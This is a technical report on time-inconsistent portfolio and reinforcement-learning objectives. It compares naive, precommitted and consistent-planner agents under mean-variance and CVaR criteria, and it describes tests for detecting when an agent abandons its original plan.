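An agent can buy the risky asset after a fall and still be retreating from its original plan. Suppose that the asset suddenly falls by 10% at year five, when each agent has a wealth of 1.51. The fall reduces the value of each agent's holding, so even an agent that wants an unchanged exposure has to buy. The agent with constant a buys 0.11, but under its original plan it would have bought 0.27. An agent with a fixed target buys 0.55, and the agent that divides by wealth sells about 0.01.

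An agent can reverse the direction of its trades without changing its rule. If it keeps its risky share above 100%, it has to sell after a fall, because the fall reduces its wealth by a larger percentage than the asset's price. If it keeps the share below 100%, it has to buy after a fall. In the standard example, the risky share of the agent that divides by wealth drops below 100% shortly before the end of the sixth year. Until then the agent sells when the market falls and buys when it rises, and for the last four years it does the opposite.

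## The risk the agent ends up taking compared with the risk it intended

An agent that abandons its plan, whether to take less risk or more, ends up with a different distribution of final outcomes from the one it chose. Scoring both distributions with the original objective shows how much the agent lost by changing its plan. In some problems, it would have scored better by taking no risk.

### The sub-optimality gap

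Rudloff and colleagues define the sub-optimality gap as

(planned value − implemented value)/planned value.

The planned value is what the best plan at the start scores under the starting objective. The implemented value is what the agent's final wealth scores under that same objective when the agent re-solves at every step.

In the two-period tree, with equal weights on the mean and CVaR, the plan has a mean of 1.3125 and a worst outcome of 0.75, so its score is 1.031. The naive investor, who sells after a gain, has a mean of 1.125 and the same worst outcome, so the score is 0.9375, which is 9.09% lower than the plan's.

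Holding only the safe asset scores 1, so the investor planned to beat it by 0.031 but ended up 0.0625 below it. The percentage gap understates this shortfall because the planned value includes the investor's initial wealth. In the earlier two-stage CVaR tree, the plan scored 0.7 and the actual choices scored 0, a gap of 100%. Adding 10 to every outcome in that tree would reduce the gap to 6.5% without changing any choice. Percentages are comparable only between problems with similar starting positions, and they mean little when the planned value is close to zero or negative.

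The gap cannot be negative if the agent could have chosen its actual strategy at the start. The agent with a fixed money target and unlimited credit ends at exactly 1.95, which is better than its plan, but only by following a strategy that its problem excluded.

Rudloff and colleagues also calculated the gap for longer versions of the tree:

| Weight on CVaR | 2 periods | 3 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
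|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 13.6% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 23.0% | 29.2% | 28.1% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 14.3% | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 10.8% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63.1% |

The gap is zero at weights of 0 and 1 for every horizon tested. An investor with a weight of 0 maximises the mean, which is a time-consistent objective, and one with a weight of 1 plans to hold the safe asset and does so.

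The gap levels off because the investor departs from its plan mainly in the last few periods. With equal weights and ten periods, the naive investor puts all its wealth into the risky asset for eight periods, half in the ninth and none in the tenth. A fully invested period multiplies expected wealth by 1.25 and a half-invested one by 1.125. The worst outcome over ten periods is close to zero under both the planned and implemented strategies, so the score is roughly half of expected wealth, and the best plan therefore stays almost fully invested throughout. The implemented score is about 1.125/1.25² = 72% of the planned one.

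A larger gap does not necessarily make investing a worse decision. The equal-weights investor's gap is three times as large over ten periods as over two, but the investor still scores about 3.35 over ten periods, compared with 1 for the safe asset. These figures are extreme because the risky asset either doubles or halves in each period, which makes it much more rewarding and much riskier than a share index over a year.

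With a weight of 0.9, the plan includes no risk if there are only five periods. A longer horizon makes a first stake attractive because gains from it can support larger and larger bets later, but the investor will decline the last of these bets. Rudloff and colleagues conclude that the first decision of an inconsistent policy is suboptimal because it relies on later decisions that the investor will not carry out.

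### Realised means and variances in the standard example

A mean-variance agent with constant risk aversion achieves its planned mean. Under its original plan, the agent would take more exposure after losses and less after gains, but the average of those exposures at each date equals the exposure it chooses when it re-solves. Both strategies therefore have the same expected gain, with a mean final wealth of 1.95.

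What the agent loses is the adjustment that would have brought good and bad outcomes closer together. The planned variance is (exp(qT) − 1)/a². For the re-solved strategy, van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2021), in *On the Distribution of Terminal Wealth under Dynamic Mean-Variance Optimal Investment Strategies*, give a formula that in the present notation is

(exp(2qT) − 1)/(2a²).

Re-solving multiplies the variance by (exp(qT) + 1)/2. Over ten years this factor is 1.73, which raises the standard deviation from 0.60 to 0.79. With one year left it is only 1.05, so the increase is large mainly over long horizons.

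An agent that divides its risk aversion, a, by its wealth also misses its planned mean. Its stake grows with its wealth, and a formula from Chen and Zhou gives a realised mean of 2.34. The realised standard deviation is 1.87, twice the 0.93 of an efficient plan with the same mean. As a falls, the planned mean grows in proportion to 1/a, but the realised mean grows exponentially in 1/a. With a = 1, the agent plans for a mean of 2.68 and a standard deviation of 1.21, but gets a mean of 4.50 and a standard deviation of 11.1.

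| Strategy, with a = 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Average of worst 5% | Chance of ending in debt | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, kept | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 1.59 |
| Re-solved, constant a | 1.95 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.7% | 1.32 |
| Re-solved, a divided by wealth | 2.34 | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0% | −1.14 |
| Consistent planner, constant a | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.02% | 1.45 |
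| Riskless lending | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 0% | 1.22 |

Both re-solving agents take more risk than they intended when risk is measured by variance, but less when it is measured by CVaR with a tail share of 5%. The original plan keeps adding to its exposure as wealth falls, which leaves a few very bad outcomes, whereas much of the extra variance of the re-solved strategies comes from unusually good outcomes.

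The starting objective penalises some of those good outcomes. By the earlier calculation, an extra unit of wealth has negative value under this objective once final wealth is more than 1/a above its mean. Here that level is 2.45, exactly the upper limit of the original plan. The agent with constant a finishes above 2.45 in about 26% of runs.

*Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) studies a modified objective that removes the penalty on large gains. It scores each distribution by the highest mean-variance score the investor could reach by giving away part of the money. The agent with constant a could raise its score from 1.32 to 1.45 by giving away everything above 2.27. Giving money away would not improve the original plan, which still scores 1.59. The sub-optimality gap therefore falls from 16.8% to 8.8%, so nearly half of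 it comes from the penalty on large gains. The rest remains even for an investor who always prefers more money to less.

### Why the re-solved policy is inefficient

A strategy is mean-variance efficient if no other strategy with the same mean has a lower variance. Chen and Zhou prove that the naive policy is inefficient from every date before the last for an investor whose target mean is proportional to current wealth. This includes the case where risk aversion is divided by wealth. They assume that trading is continuous and has no costs, and that interest rates, expected returns and volatilities may change over time, but only in a known way. To compare policies, they simplify the market to one risky asset with constant parameters.

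Starting from any date and any positive wealth, the naive policy produces some expected final wealth M. Of all the strategies with mean M, exactly one has the lowest variance. It has the same form as the starting plan in the standard example, so its exposure falls as wealth rises, while the naive investor's exposure rises with wealth. The naive policy is therefore a different strategy, so its variance must be higher.

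The same reasoning applies to the agent with constant a, whose exposure does not depend on wealth. The uniqueness result holds only for strategies whose total squared exposure has a finite expected value, so the reasoning does not apply to the fixed-target agent with unlimited credit.

The naive investor also holds a larger risky share than Chen and Zhou's two kinds of consistent planner. The two kinds differ in how they evaluate brief departures from their own rule. Under a "weak" equilibrium, a departure's benefit per unit of time approaches zero or a negative number as the departure gets shorter. Under a "regular" equilibrium, no sufficiently short departure that still meets the target mean reduces the variance.

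With risk aversion divided by wealth, the naive share is (m/(as²))exp((q − r)τ). The weak-equilibrium share c satisfies

c = (m/(as²))[exp(−∫(r + mc + s²c²)) + a exp(−∫s²c²) − a],

with the integrals running from now to the deadline. The last two terms in the square brackets cannot add up to more than zero, because the exponential between them is at most 1. In the first term, r + mc + s²c² is greater than r − q for every c, since q + mc + s²c² is always positive. The first term is therefore smaller than exp((q − r)τ), which makes c smaller than the naive share.

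The regular-equilibrium share is

(r + (q − r)exp(qτ))/(m(a exp(rτ) + exp(qτ) − 1)).

Replacing the numerator with q exp(qτ) makes it larger, and dropping exp(qτ) − 1 from the denominator makes the denominator smaller. Both changes raise the fraction, and the result is again the naive share.

In the standard example, the weak-equilibrium planner starts with a risky share of about 29%, against 82% for the regular planner. Unlike the regular planner, it increases that share as the deadline approaches. Because the two consistent planners differ so much, "more than a consistent planner would hold" is not a precise measure of excess risk.

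### When lending would have been better

For the agent with constant a, one can work out when re-solving becomes worse than taking no risk. Write E for exp(qT). Relative to riskless lending, the agent raises its mean by (E − 1)/a and incurs a variance penalty of (E² − 1)/(4a). The difference is

(E − 1)(3 − E)/(4a).

This is positive only while E is below 3, which means qT must be below ln 3, or about 1.10. In the standard example, T must therefore be below 12.2 years. Vigna gives an equivalent formula for the starting score, which implies the same limit.

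The agent's advantage over lending is largest, at 0.125, for a horizon of 7.7 years, where E = 2, and falls to 0.099 at ten years. At twenty years the agent plans for a score of 2.75 but achieves −0.43, while lending gives 1.49. The agent still reaches its planned mean of 4.02, but with a standard deviation of 2.11 instead of the planned 1.12.

The horizon beyond which re-solving is worse than lending does not depend on wealth or on a. A more cautious agent plans for and takes proportionally less risk, so its loss is smaller but begins at the same horizon. The limit is shorter when the ratio of excess return to volatility is higher. If the ratio were 0.5 instead of 0.3, re-solving would be worse than lending for any horizon above 4.4 years. With risk aversion divided by wealth, the limit is about four and a half years in the standard example. A consistent planner with constant a scores qT/(2a)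 above lending, so it never does worse than lending.

Re-solving can work against an objective more directly. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) considers an investor who wants the highest possible median of final wealth and insures a minimum level. If the investor switches at every moment to the plan with the highest median, the median it actually obtains tends to the insured minimum, the lowest the insurance allows, whatever wealth it starts from. Close to the deadline it takes an unlimited amount of risk relative to its wealth, and in a typical run the resulting fluctuations eliminate almost all wealth above the minimum.

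### Final wealth at equal means

Comparing agents with the same a is not entirely fair, because a consistent planner with a = 2 aims for a lower mean. Van Staden and colleagues adjust each strategy so that all have the same expected final wealth. Their investor has no view on which approach to time inconsistency is right and cares only about the resulting distribution of final wealth. They assume that trading is free and continues even when the investor is in debt, and they test the formulas with US market data from 1926 to 2014.

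Setting the mean to 1.95 in the standard example gives:

| Strategy | Standard deviation | Median | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 0.60 | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| Consistent planner, constant a | 0.77 | 1.95 | 0.36 |
| Naive, constant a | 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.31 |
| Constant risky share of 78% | 1.03 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Naive, a divided by wealth | 1.05 | 1.72 | 0.62 |

Van Staden and colleagues prove that the naive agent with constant a is more likely than the consistent planner to finish below any given wealth level that is under the target mean. Final wealth is normally distributed with the same mean for both, but the naive agent's has a larger variance and so more probability in each tail. The naive agent is therefore also more likely to finish well above the target, and an investor who valued very high outcomes enough could prefer its strategy.

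The naive agent's variance is higher because it takes too much of its risk early. When exposure does not depend on wealth, the lowest-variance way to earn a given expected gain is to spread its effect on final wealth evenly over time, as the consistent planner does. The naive agent's exposure, after allowing for interest, is 2.46 times as large at the start as at the end. The difference between their standard deviations is small over ten years but grows with the horizon. The naive agent's standard deviation stays above 71% of its expected gain over lending however long it invests, while the consistent planner's ratio falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

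The precommitted strategy has the lowest variance and the highest median, but van Staden and colleagues find that it has a worse left tail. It ends above the target mean in 68% of runs but has rare, very large losses, which an investor who chose it only for its low variance might not expect.

They also find that a constant risky share beats the consistent planner with wealth-scaled risk aversion at every outcome below the target. The same reasoning applies to the naive agent in the last row, because both strategies have lognormal final wealth and varying the share over time adds variance without raising the mean. But to end with a mean of 1.95, the naive agent would need a = 2.78, at which it would expect a mean of only 1.75. An agent that believed its own plans could not choose the coefficient this way, though a designer who had simulated its behaviour could.

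Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2021), in *Practical investment consequences of the scalarization parameter formulation*, raise a further doubt about dividing risk aversion by wealth. They cite Cong and Oosterlee's observation that the rule makes it easy to lose money and hard to recover it, because investors gamble when rich and hardly invest when poor. They also cite studies in which consistent planners with this rule did better under trading restrictions. A restriction normally can't improve an optimiser's result, but it can help these planners because it also binds their later selves. A ban on buying the risky asset would likewise raise the naive investor's score in the two-period tree from 0.9375 to 1.

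### The dispute over dynamic optimality

In *Optimal mean-variance portfolio selection*, Pedersen and Peskir pose the mean-variance problem again at every date and call the resulting strategy dynamically optimal. As van Staden and colleagues state the definition, a strategy is dynamically optimal if its action at each date and wealth is the first action of some plan that does at least as well as every plan with a different first action. A strategy that always takes the first action of the best current plan meets this condition by construction.

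Chen and Zhou object that the policy is "certainly not 'dynamically optimal' in any sense". Their proof supports them if optimality refers to what the agent actually does from a given date onwards. Pedersen and Peskir's definition instead checks each action together with a continuation that the agent will not carry out. The two claims can therefore both be true, but readers may wrongly conclude from the label that the agent's behaviour is as good as its plans. Černý and colleagues use "dynamically optimal" in a third sense, for the best trading plan under the starting objective, which is roughly what the others call precommitment.

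Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, distinguishes two properties that participants in this dispute conflate. A strategy is tail-optimal at a date if following it from then to the end achieves the best possible score. An agent is preferences-consistent at a date if its action then is optimal for its objective at that date. The naive agent is preferences-consistent at every date, but its strategy is never tail-optimal. The precommitted agent has both properties at the start. The consistent planner has neither with respect to the original objective, although it behaves exactly like an agent with a different, time-consistent objective, which for constant a is an exponential utility of final wealth.

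In her 2020 paper Vigna tries to compare the strategies at later dates too. For each date, she takes the mean-variance score that an investor will then assign to the rest of its own strategy, and averages this over everything that might have happened by then. The table shows these averages for the standard example:

| Strategy, constant a | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
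| Consistent planner | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Naive | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.95 |

Vigna proves that the consistent planner has a higher average score than the naive investor until a single break-even date, and a lower one after it. The date depends only on the horizon and the ratio of excess return to volatility. It falls 1.28 years after the start in this example, and in Vigna's examples it ranges from two months into a ten-year horizon to 17 years into a forty-year one.

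An investor would do worse by switching to the naive policy at the break-even date, because the consistent planner's policy scores higher from every date and wealth before the deadline. For example, given the same wealth at year five, the consistent planner's policy scores 0.113 above lending and the naive policy 0.102. The naive investor leads in the table because its average wealth by year five is 1.51, against 1.31 for the consistent planner. It earned the difference by taking more risk in the first five years, which a score calculated at year five leaves out.

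Vigna also concludes that the precommitted investor has the highest average score at every date before the last. Her formula for this investor squares the expected distance from its target, but the average remaining variance depends on the expected squared distance. Correcting this raises the remaining variance at year five from 0.142 to 0.223, which matches the earlier law-of-total-variance calculation. The naive investor has only 0.182 left by then, because most of its much larger total variance has already resolved. With the correction, which the table includes, the naive investor has a higher average score than the precommitted one after about 3.6 years. The correction does not affect her comparison with the consistent planner.

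### Whose objective should judge

The later the date of judgement, the more these averages favour risk. At the deadline no variance remains, so the score is final wealth, and the strategy with the highest mean ranks first however much risk it took. The agent that divides risk aversion by wealth therefore scores best in the example, with a mean of 2.34, and would score higher still if it doubled its exposure. *Constrained Dynamic Optimality and Binomial Terminal Wealth*, Pedersen and Peskir's later paper, favours the re-solved strategy in a problem with a floor on wealth, but that conclusion also depends on judging from later positions.

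One way to avoid choosing a date is to ask whether another strategy is better from every date. Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, proposes this test, known in economics as Pareto optimality, and constructs a case without risk in which the naive agent fails it. At each date t, the agent wants its effort at every later date s to equal 2(s − t), and it tries to minimise the total deviation from this schedule. The schedule always starts at zero, so the naive agent never makes any effort, and its total deviation from date t is (T − t)², where T is the end date. An effort of T − s at each date s would have made the total deviation a sixth smaller from every date before T.

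The naive agent with constant a fails a similar test in the standard example, because the consistent planner's policy scores higher from every earlier date and every level of wealth. This is a stronger criticism than the sub-optimality gap because it applies even if we don't treat the starting date as special. Consistent planning can also fail the test. Zhang gives another example in which the only equilibrium strategy is worse than an alternative at every date before the end. The precommitted strategy passes because no other strategy scores higher at the start.

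When the better strategy depends on the date from which it is judged, Vigna finds "no clear-cut answer" and suggests that investors may attach different importance to different dates. That seems reasonable for someone investing their own money, who by year five may care only about the risk still ahead and need not treat the distribution they wanted five years earlier as binding.

The case for the starting objective is stronger when one party sets the objective and another carries it out. Suppose a client chooses a = 2 after seeing that it gives a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A manager who re-solves every day delivers a standard deviation of 0.79. The manager cannot defend this by showing that each day's plan was optimal, because the client never chose among those later plans. If the client had asked the manager to apply a = 2 afresh each day, the manager would have followed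 the instruction, and the mistake would be in the figures the client relied on.

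## Learning agents that apply CVaR afresh at each decision

A manager who re-solves every day knows the odds and can calculate each plan, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers often make such an agent cautious by having it apply CVaR with the same α at every decision. This resembles naive re-optimisation, but a trained agent acts differently because its predictions already include its own later choices.

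### The fixed-α rule

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its return is the sum of all later rewards, usually with a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Standard methods learn the mean return that follows each action in each state. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return, by repeating three steps:

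1. The agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state.
2. It picks the action it would now take there and looks up its current estimate of the return distribution for that action.
3. It discounts this distribution, adds the reward, and moves its estimate for the first action slightly towards the result.

A common cautious rule is to pick, in every state, the action whose return has the highest CVaR at a fixed α. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) trace this rule to papers by Will Dabney and colleagues (2018) and Ramtin Keramati and colleagues (2020). The 2018 paper introduced implicit quantile networks, neural networks that take a probability and output the corresponding quantile of the return. Averaging the quantiles for probabilities below α gives the CVaR, so an existing algorithm needs few changes to become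 risk-averse. Moghimi and Ku note that Dabney and colleagues did not address the theoretical properties of the resulting policies.

The rule resets the tail share to α in every state, as a naive agent does. A naive agent scores each action by the best plan that could follow it, but in step 2 the learning agent uses the distribution that follows if it applies the fixed-α rule again in the next state. Its predictions of its own later choices may be wrong early in training, but they are correct once its estimates have settled. It is then a consistent planner, like Gagne and Dayan's grid-world agent. It never works out the best static plan, so it doesn't abandon one.

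*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with a small game. The agent uses α = 0.1 and chooses twice between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | CVaR from the start | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | gamble | gamble | 79 | 178 |
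| Naive | gamble | certain loss | −15 | 84 |
| Trained with the fixed-α rule | certain loss | certain loss | −10 | −10 |

Gambling twice has a CVaR of 79 (the paper's table gives 7.9, but the outcomes it lists give 79). Both gambles fail only 1% of the time, so most of the worst tenth of outcomes combine one loss of 10 and one gain of 100. A single gamble fails 10% of the time, so its CVaR is −10. The naive agent gambles first because it plans to gamble again, but at the second choice it takes the certain loss. The trained agent's first choice takes that later certain loss into account, so it doesn't gamble at the first choice either. It scores higher than the naive agent on the starting objective, but it always loses 10, while gambling twice gains 178 on average.

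Zhou and colleagues also trained a tabular version of the implicit quantile method on this game. The method learned the second choice first, because the return from there does not depend on what came before. It settled on the certain loss, then estimated the first choice using only futures that included that loss. Longer training cannot correct this. Zhou and colleagues prove that repeating the update is guaranteed to reach the best static score only if the risk measure is the mean or an affine function of it.

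### Neither static nor nested CVaR

Lim and Malik construct two problems to show that the trained agent in general optimises neither static nor nested CVaR, even though it effectively works backwards with the same α at every step, as an agent optimising nested CVaR would. Both problems use a lottery that pays 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, and a certain payment that is much smaller than p. The numbers below use p = 0.3, a certain payment of 0.01 and α = 0.2, which satisfy their conditions.

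In the first problem, the agent chooses at the start between the certain 0.01 and up to two tries at the lottery, the second only if the first fails. Both tries fail 9% of the time, so the static CVaR of playing is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. Under nested CVaR, the second try scores 0 because its 30% chance of failure covers the whole 20% tail, and the first try then scores 0 for the same reason. An agent that optimised nested CVaR would therefore take the 0.01. An agent using the fixed-α rule computes CVaR over the whole distribution of outcomes, so it plays.

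In the second problem, the agent must make the first try, and it chooses between a second try and the 0.01 only if the first fails. Under the fixed-α rule, it then values the second try at 0 and takes the 0.01. Measured from the start, this gives a static CVaR of 0.01, whereas trying again would have given 0.55.

Static and nested CVaR thus favour different choices in both problems, and the agent's choices match static CVaR in the first and nested CVaR in the second. Lack of memory does not explain the second result, because the best plan under static CVaR there is always to try again, which the agent could have represented without memory.

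### Experiments in a grid and a car

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rule in a small grid world. The agent moves from the top left corner to the bottom right and loses 2 at every step. Blue squares always give 20, yellow squares give 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, and orange squares subtract 100. Each blue or yellow square gives a reward at most once. The implicit quantile agent repeatedly settled on a route through the blue squares, learning the last moves first and the earlier ones later. Lim and Malik's method did slightly better, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its remaining shortfall to approximation in its CVaR estimates. Their own method, Trajectory Q-Learning, found a route with a much higher CVaR. They designed the grid to expose this problem, so the result shows that the failure can persist after training, but not how common it is.

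In their continuous test, a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives random penalties that depend on how hard it accelerates. With large penalties, the baseline that used the fixed rule hardly learned to complete the task, while Trajectory Q-Learning consistently found a better policy. With small penalties, the difference shrank and both methods could learn an optimal policy.

Trajectory Q-Learning predicts the return of the whole episode, including past rewards, from the sequence of states and actions so far. That sequence does not include the rewards the agent received. At the second choice in the game above, the agent therefore still treats the result of its first gamble as uncertain and calculates a CVaR of 79 for gambling again.

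This works when chance affects only the rewards, and Zhou and colleagues mainly discuss problems in which each action leads to a known next state. In the two-stage CVaR tree, however, an agent that reaches B already knows it has missed the prize. Its past reward is now fixed, so it adds the same amount to the CVaR of every option. By the paper's definitions, an agent using the method would go right at B, just as a naive agent does. Zhou and colleagues' claim that the method finds the optimal policy for every risk measure of this type therefore seems too broad for problems with random transitions.

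### Recording the reward so far

A more general remedy is to add the reward collected so far to the state and change the choice rule to account for it. The new rule is essential because an agent that records its past reward but still picks the action with the best fixed-α CVaR will make the same choices as before.

In Lim and Malik's method, the agent uses CVaR only to choose its first action, then sets a threshold at the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward, it subtracts the reward from the threshold, divides by γ, and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new threshold. They prove that this carries out the best static plan if that plan is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the agent has learned the plan's return distributions. Training reached those distributions in simple problems with known solutions, but whether it always does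 is unknown. On both synthetic and real data, they report finding better CVaR policies than the earlier methods did.

In other problems, the best action in the same state depends on what the agent has already earned. Suppose that it makes three successive choices between the rewards of the blue and yellow squares, again with α = 0.1:

| Agent | Behaviour | CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fixed-α rule | takes 20 every time | 60 |
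| Naive | gambles once, then takes 20 twice | 40 |
| Best fixed sequence | gambles every time | 84 |
| Records its rewards | gambles until one gamble pays, then takes 20 | 92 |

The recording agent starts with a threshold of 120. If its first gamble fails, it still needs 120, so it gambles again. If the gamble succeeds, it needs only 20 more, which it can secure by taking the certain 20. Once every remaining outcome would leave it above the threshold, it is indifferent between its options.

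This indifference can greatly reduce the agent's mean return. An agent whose first gamble succeeds needs only one more 20, but its objective does not rule out taking 20 twice. If it always takes 20 after a success, its mean is 132. If it gambles whenever doing so cannot take it below 120, its mean is 204, with the same CVaR. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that such ties also slow down learning, because the agent gets no signal that separates the tied actions. They recommend adding a small weight on the mean.

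The agent must also find the right starting threshold. Lim and Malik describe a procedure from Bäuerle and Ott that alternates between finding the best plan for a given threshold and resetting the threshold to that plan's α-quantile. In Zhou and colleagues' game, this procedure can stop at a suboptimal plan. With a threshold of −10, the best plan is to take the certain loss twice. That plan always returns −10, so the threshold stays at −10 and the agent never finds the plan worth 79.

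Moghimi and colleagues avoid this by searching a grid of starting thresholds. They build on 2025 work by Pires and colleagues, who call the recorded quantity a "stock". The stock equals the rewards so far minus the starting threshold, rescaled for discounting. A single network learns return distributions for many values of the stock, and the agent compares the scores of the possible starting values.

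Recording rewards also makes learning harder. Lim and Malik warn that the agent may need to experience the same transition under many different thresholds. The expanded problem gives no reward until the end of an episode. Moghimi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Muni and colleagues that spreads the reward signal over earlier steps.

Moghimi and colleagues tested their method on an investor with initial wealth of 100, 15 portfolios to choose from and ten periods. The investor could spend 100 halfway through on a goal worth 1,000 points, and 150 at the end on a goal worth 2,000. Without discounting, a risk-neutral agent bought the early goal in 24% of runs and the late one in 77%, for a mean score of 1,782. A precommitted CVaR agent with α = 0.1 bought the early goal in 99% of runs and the late one in 1%, for a mean score of 1,007. The CVaR agent gave up a higher average for a more secure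 result, but the experiment did not include a fixed-α agent for comparison.

### The 2026 comparison of consistent and inconsistent agents

*Decoupling Time and Risk* also compares agents that keep to their starting objective with agents that don't, but the inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, not from CVaR. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The baseline, from a 2019 paper by Fedus and colleagues, restarts this curve at every decision. The method that Moghimi and colleagues call time-consistent stays on the curve it started with, so it is a precommitted agent in this report's terms.

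With k = 0.05, the value used for Atari games, the baseline always values a reward one step away at about 95% of an immediate one. The precommitted agent starts at the same ratio but reaches about 99% after 100 steps. The baseline therefore stays equally impatient throughout the game, although its starting plan was to become more patient.

Moghimi and colleagues compare the two agents in three kinds of task:

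- In the financial task, the agent holds an option to sell an asset for 100 and decides at each step whether to exercise it. The asset's price fluctuates around 100.
- In the control task, it lands a spacecraft in wind.
- In the third, it plays 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and 40 million frames per run.

The precommitted agent earned higher returns than the baseline in the financial and control tasks. On Atari, it did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean improvement of 40%.

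Part of the precommitted agent's advantage on Atari comes from an extra input, the number of steps elapsed, which the baseline lacks. When Moghimi and colleagues gave the baseline the same input but had it keep reapplying the objective at each decision, the precommitted agent still did better in 33 games. Its median improvement over the baseline fell to 8% and its mean improvement to 16%. This comparison gives a fairer estimate of how much performance the baseline loses by reapplying the objective.

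Even this estimate may reflect patience as well as consistency. The reported returns use the clipped rewards from training. If they are undiscounted totals, as is usual for Atari, they favour an agent that gives more weight to later rewards. Moghimi and colleagues also tested an agent that always used the highest of its ten discount factors. The precommitted agent beat it in 36 games, by a median of 17%, but the agent with the fixed discount factor did not observe the time either.

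The Atari agents were also all risk-neutral, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the fixed-α rule lowers performance. It is still evidence that restarting an objective at every step can lower performance in large learning problems. It compares returns rather than individual decisions, so it doesn't show how often the baseline abandoned a plan.

### When the decomposition is at fault

Some learning methods try to optimise static CVaR from the start but fail because they choose actions with the tail-share decomposition. Hau and colleagues proved that this decomposition can miss the best plan.

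A naive agent's first plan is the best available under the starting objective, and the agent would achieve the planned score if it followed that plan instead of re-solving. An agent that relies on the decomposition, by contrast, may not have a correct plan to keep. In the earlier example of the dispute, no plan achieves the score that the decomposition predicts, so holding the agent to its first plan would not help.

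The two faults can still lead to the same action, as in the dispute, where both agents fight. But in the two-stage tree, the agent that uses the decomposition goes left at B as planned, while the naive agent goes right.

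## Detecting the behaviour in simulations, trading agents and people

Two agents can take the same action even though only one has abandoned a plan. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what each agent had planned, or what a different agent would do in its place. Four tests make these comparisons. Two require access to the agent, and the other two can sometimes work from records of trades and results.

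### The four tests

The first test is a plan log:

1. Before the first action, have the agent solve its problem, and store the planned action for every later date and state, including every level of wealth it might have.
2. At each later decision, look up the stored action for the state the agent has reached.
3. Count a departure if the agent does something else, unless it has learned something the plan had not allowed for.
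4. Record how much the departure lowers the score under the starting objective. A switch between two tied actions costs nothing and may be arbitrary.

The tester has to keep the first plan throughout, because departures from yesterday's plan are tiny.

The second test is a fresh start:

1. Pick a state that the agent has reached after a gain or a loss.
2. Start a new copy of the agent there, with the same objective, market estimates, wealth, holdings and time left, but no earlier plan.
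3. Compare what the two agents do next.

A naive agent acts as the newcomer does because it is solving the same problem. A consistent planner also acts as the newcomer does, since its remaining selves face the same game whether it began today or years ago. A precommitted agent generally acts differently from the newcomer, but their actions can coincide. At year five of the standard example, both hold an exposure of 1.06 if wealth is at its planned average of 1.51. If wealth is 0.7, the precommitted agent holds 2.28, while the newcomer, with constant risk aversion, still holds 1.06. The tester should therefore choose states well away from the expected path.

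| Agent | Departs from its first plan | Acts as a newcomer would |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | yes |
| Consistent planner | no | yes |
| Precommitted | no | generally not |

An agent might both depart from its plan and differ from the newcomer. None of the three types does this, so the tester should suspect random choice or preferences that depend on the past. For example, Barberis's casino gambler measures gains and losses from the money he arrived with. A newcomer who walks in with the same cash as the gambler now holds has lost nothing and may play differently. The tester must decide whether to give the newcomer the gambler's reference point, and must make the same choice about a fixed money target. A naive agent will match a newcomer who is given the target of 1.95, but probably not one who chooses its own.

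The third test relates exposure to past profit and time left:

1. Record the exposure immediately after each decision, in money and as a share of wealth.
2. Among decisions with similar time left, estimate how exposure changes with wealth.
3. Compare this slope, and its change over time, with the pattern that each formulation predicts.

In the standard example, losing a unit of wealth raises exposure by 1.5 if the agent keeps its plan, and has no effect if it re-solves with constant risk aversion. The timing of the measurements matters because an agent that re-solves once a year follows a fixed plan in between. A tester who sampled its exposure every June might conclude that it never re-solves.

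The fourth test compares outcomes:

1. Calculate the distribution of final outcomes that the first plan implies.
2. Run the agent many times from the same start.
3. Compare the realised distribution with the planned one, and score both with the starting objective.

The shape of the distribution can reveal the behaviour sooner than the sub-optimality gap, which reduces the comparison to one number. With continuous trading, the starting plan in the standard example never ends above 2.45, but the naive agent with constant risk aversion does in about 26% of runs. Ten runs of the naive agent therefore have about a 95% chance of including at least one result above 2.45. This test doesn't distinguish a consistent planner from a precommitted agent, because both should reproduce the distribution they planned.

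### The tests on the two-stage tree

In the two-stage tree with α = 0.1, all three agents go right at A, and one run in ten reaches B.

| Agent | Plan for B, logged at A | Action at B | Newcomer's action at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | left | right | right |
| Consistent planner | right | right | right |
| Precommitted | left | left | right |

The naive agent acts exactly as the consistent planner does in every run, so distinguishing them requires their logs. Its log is identical to the precommitted agent's, and those two differ only in what they do at B.

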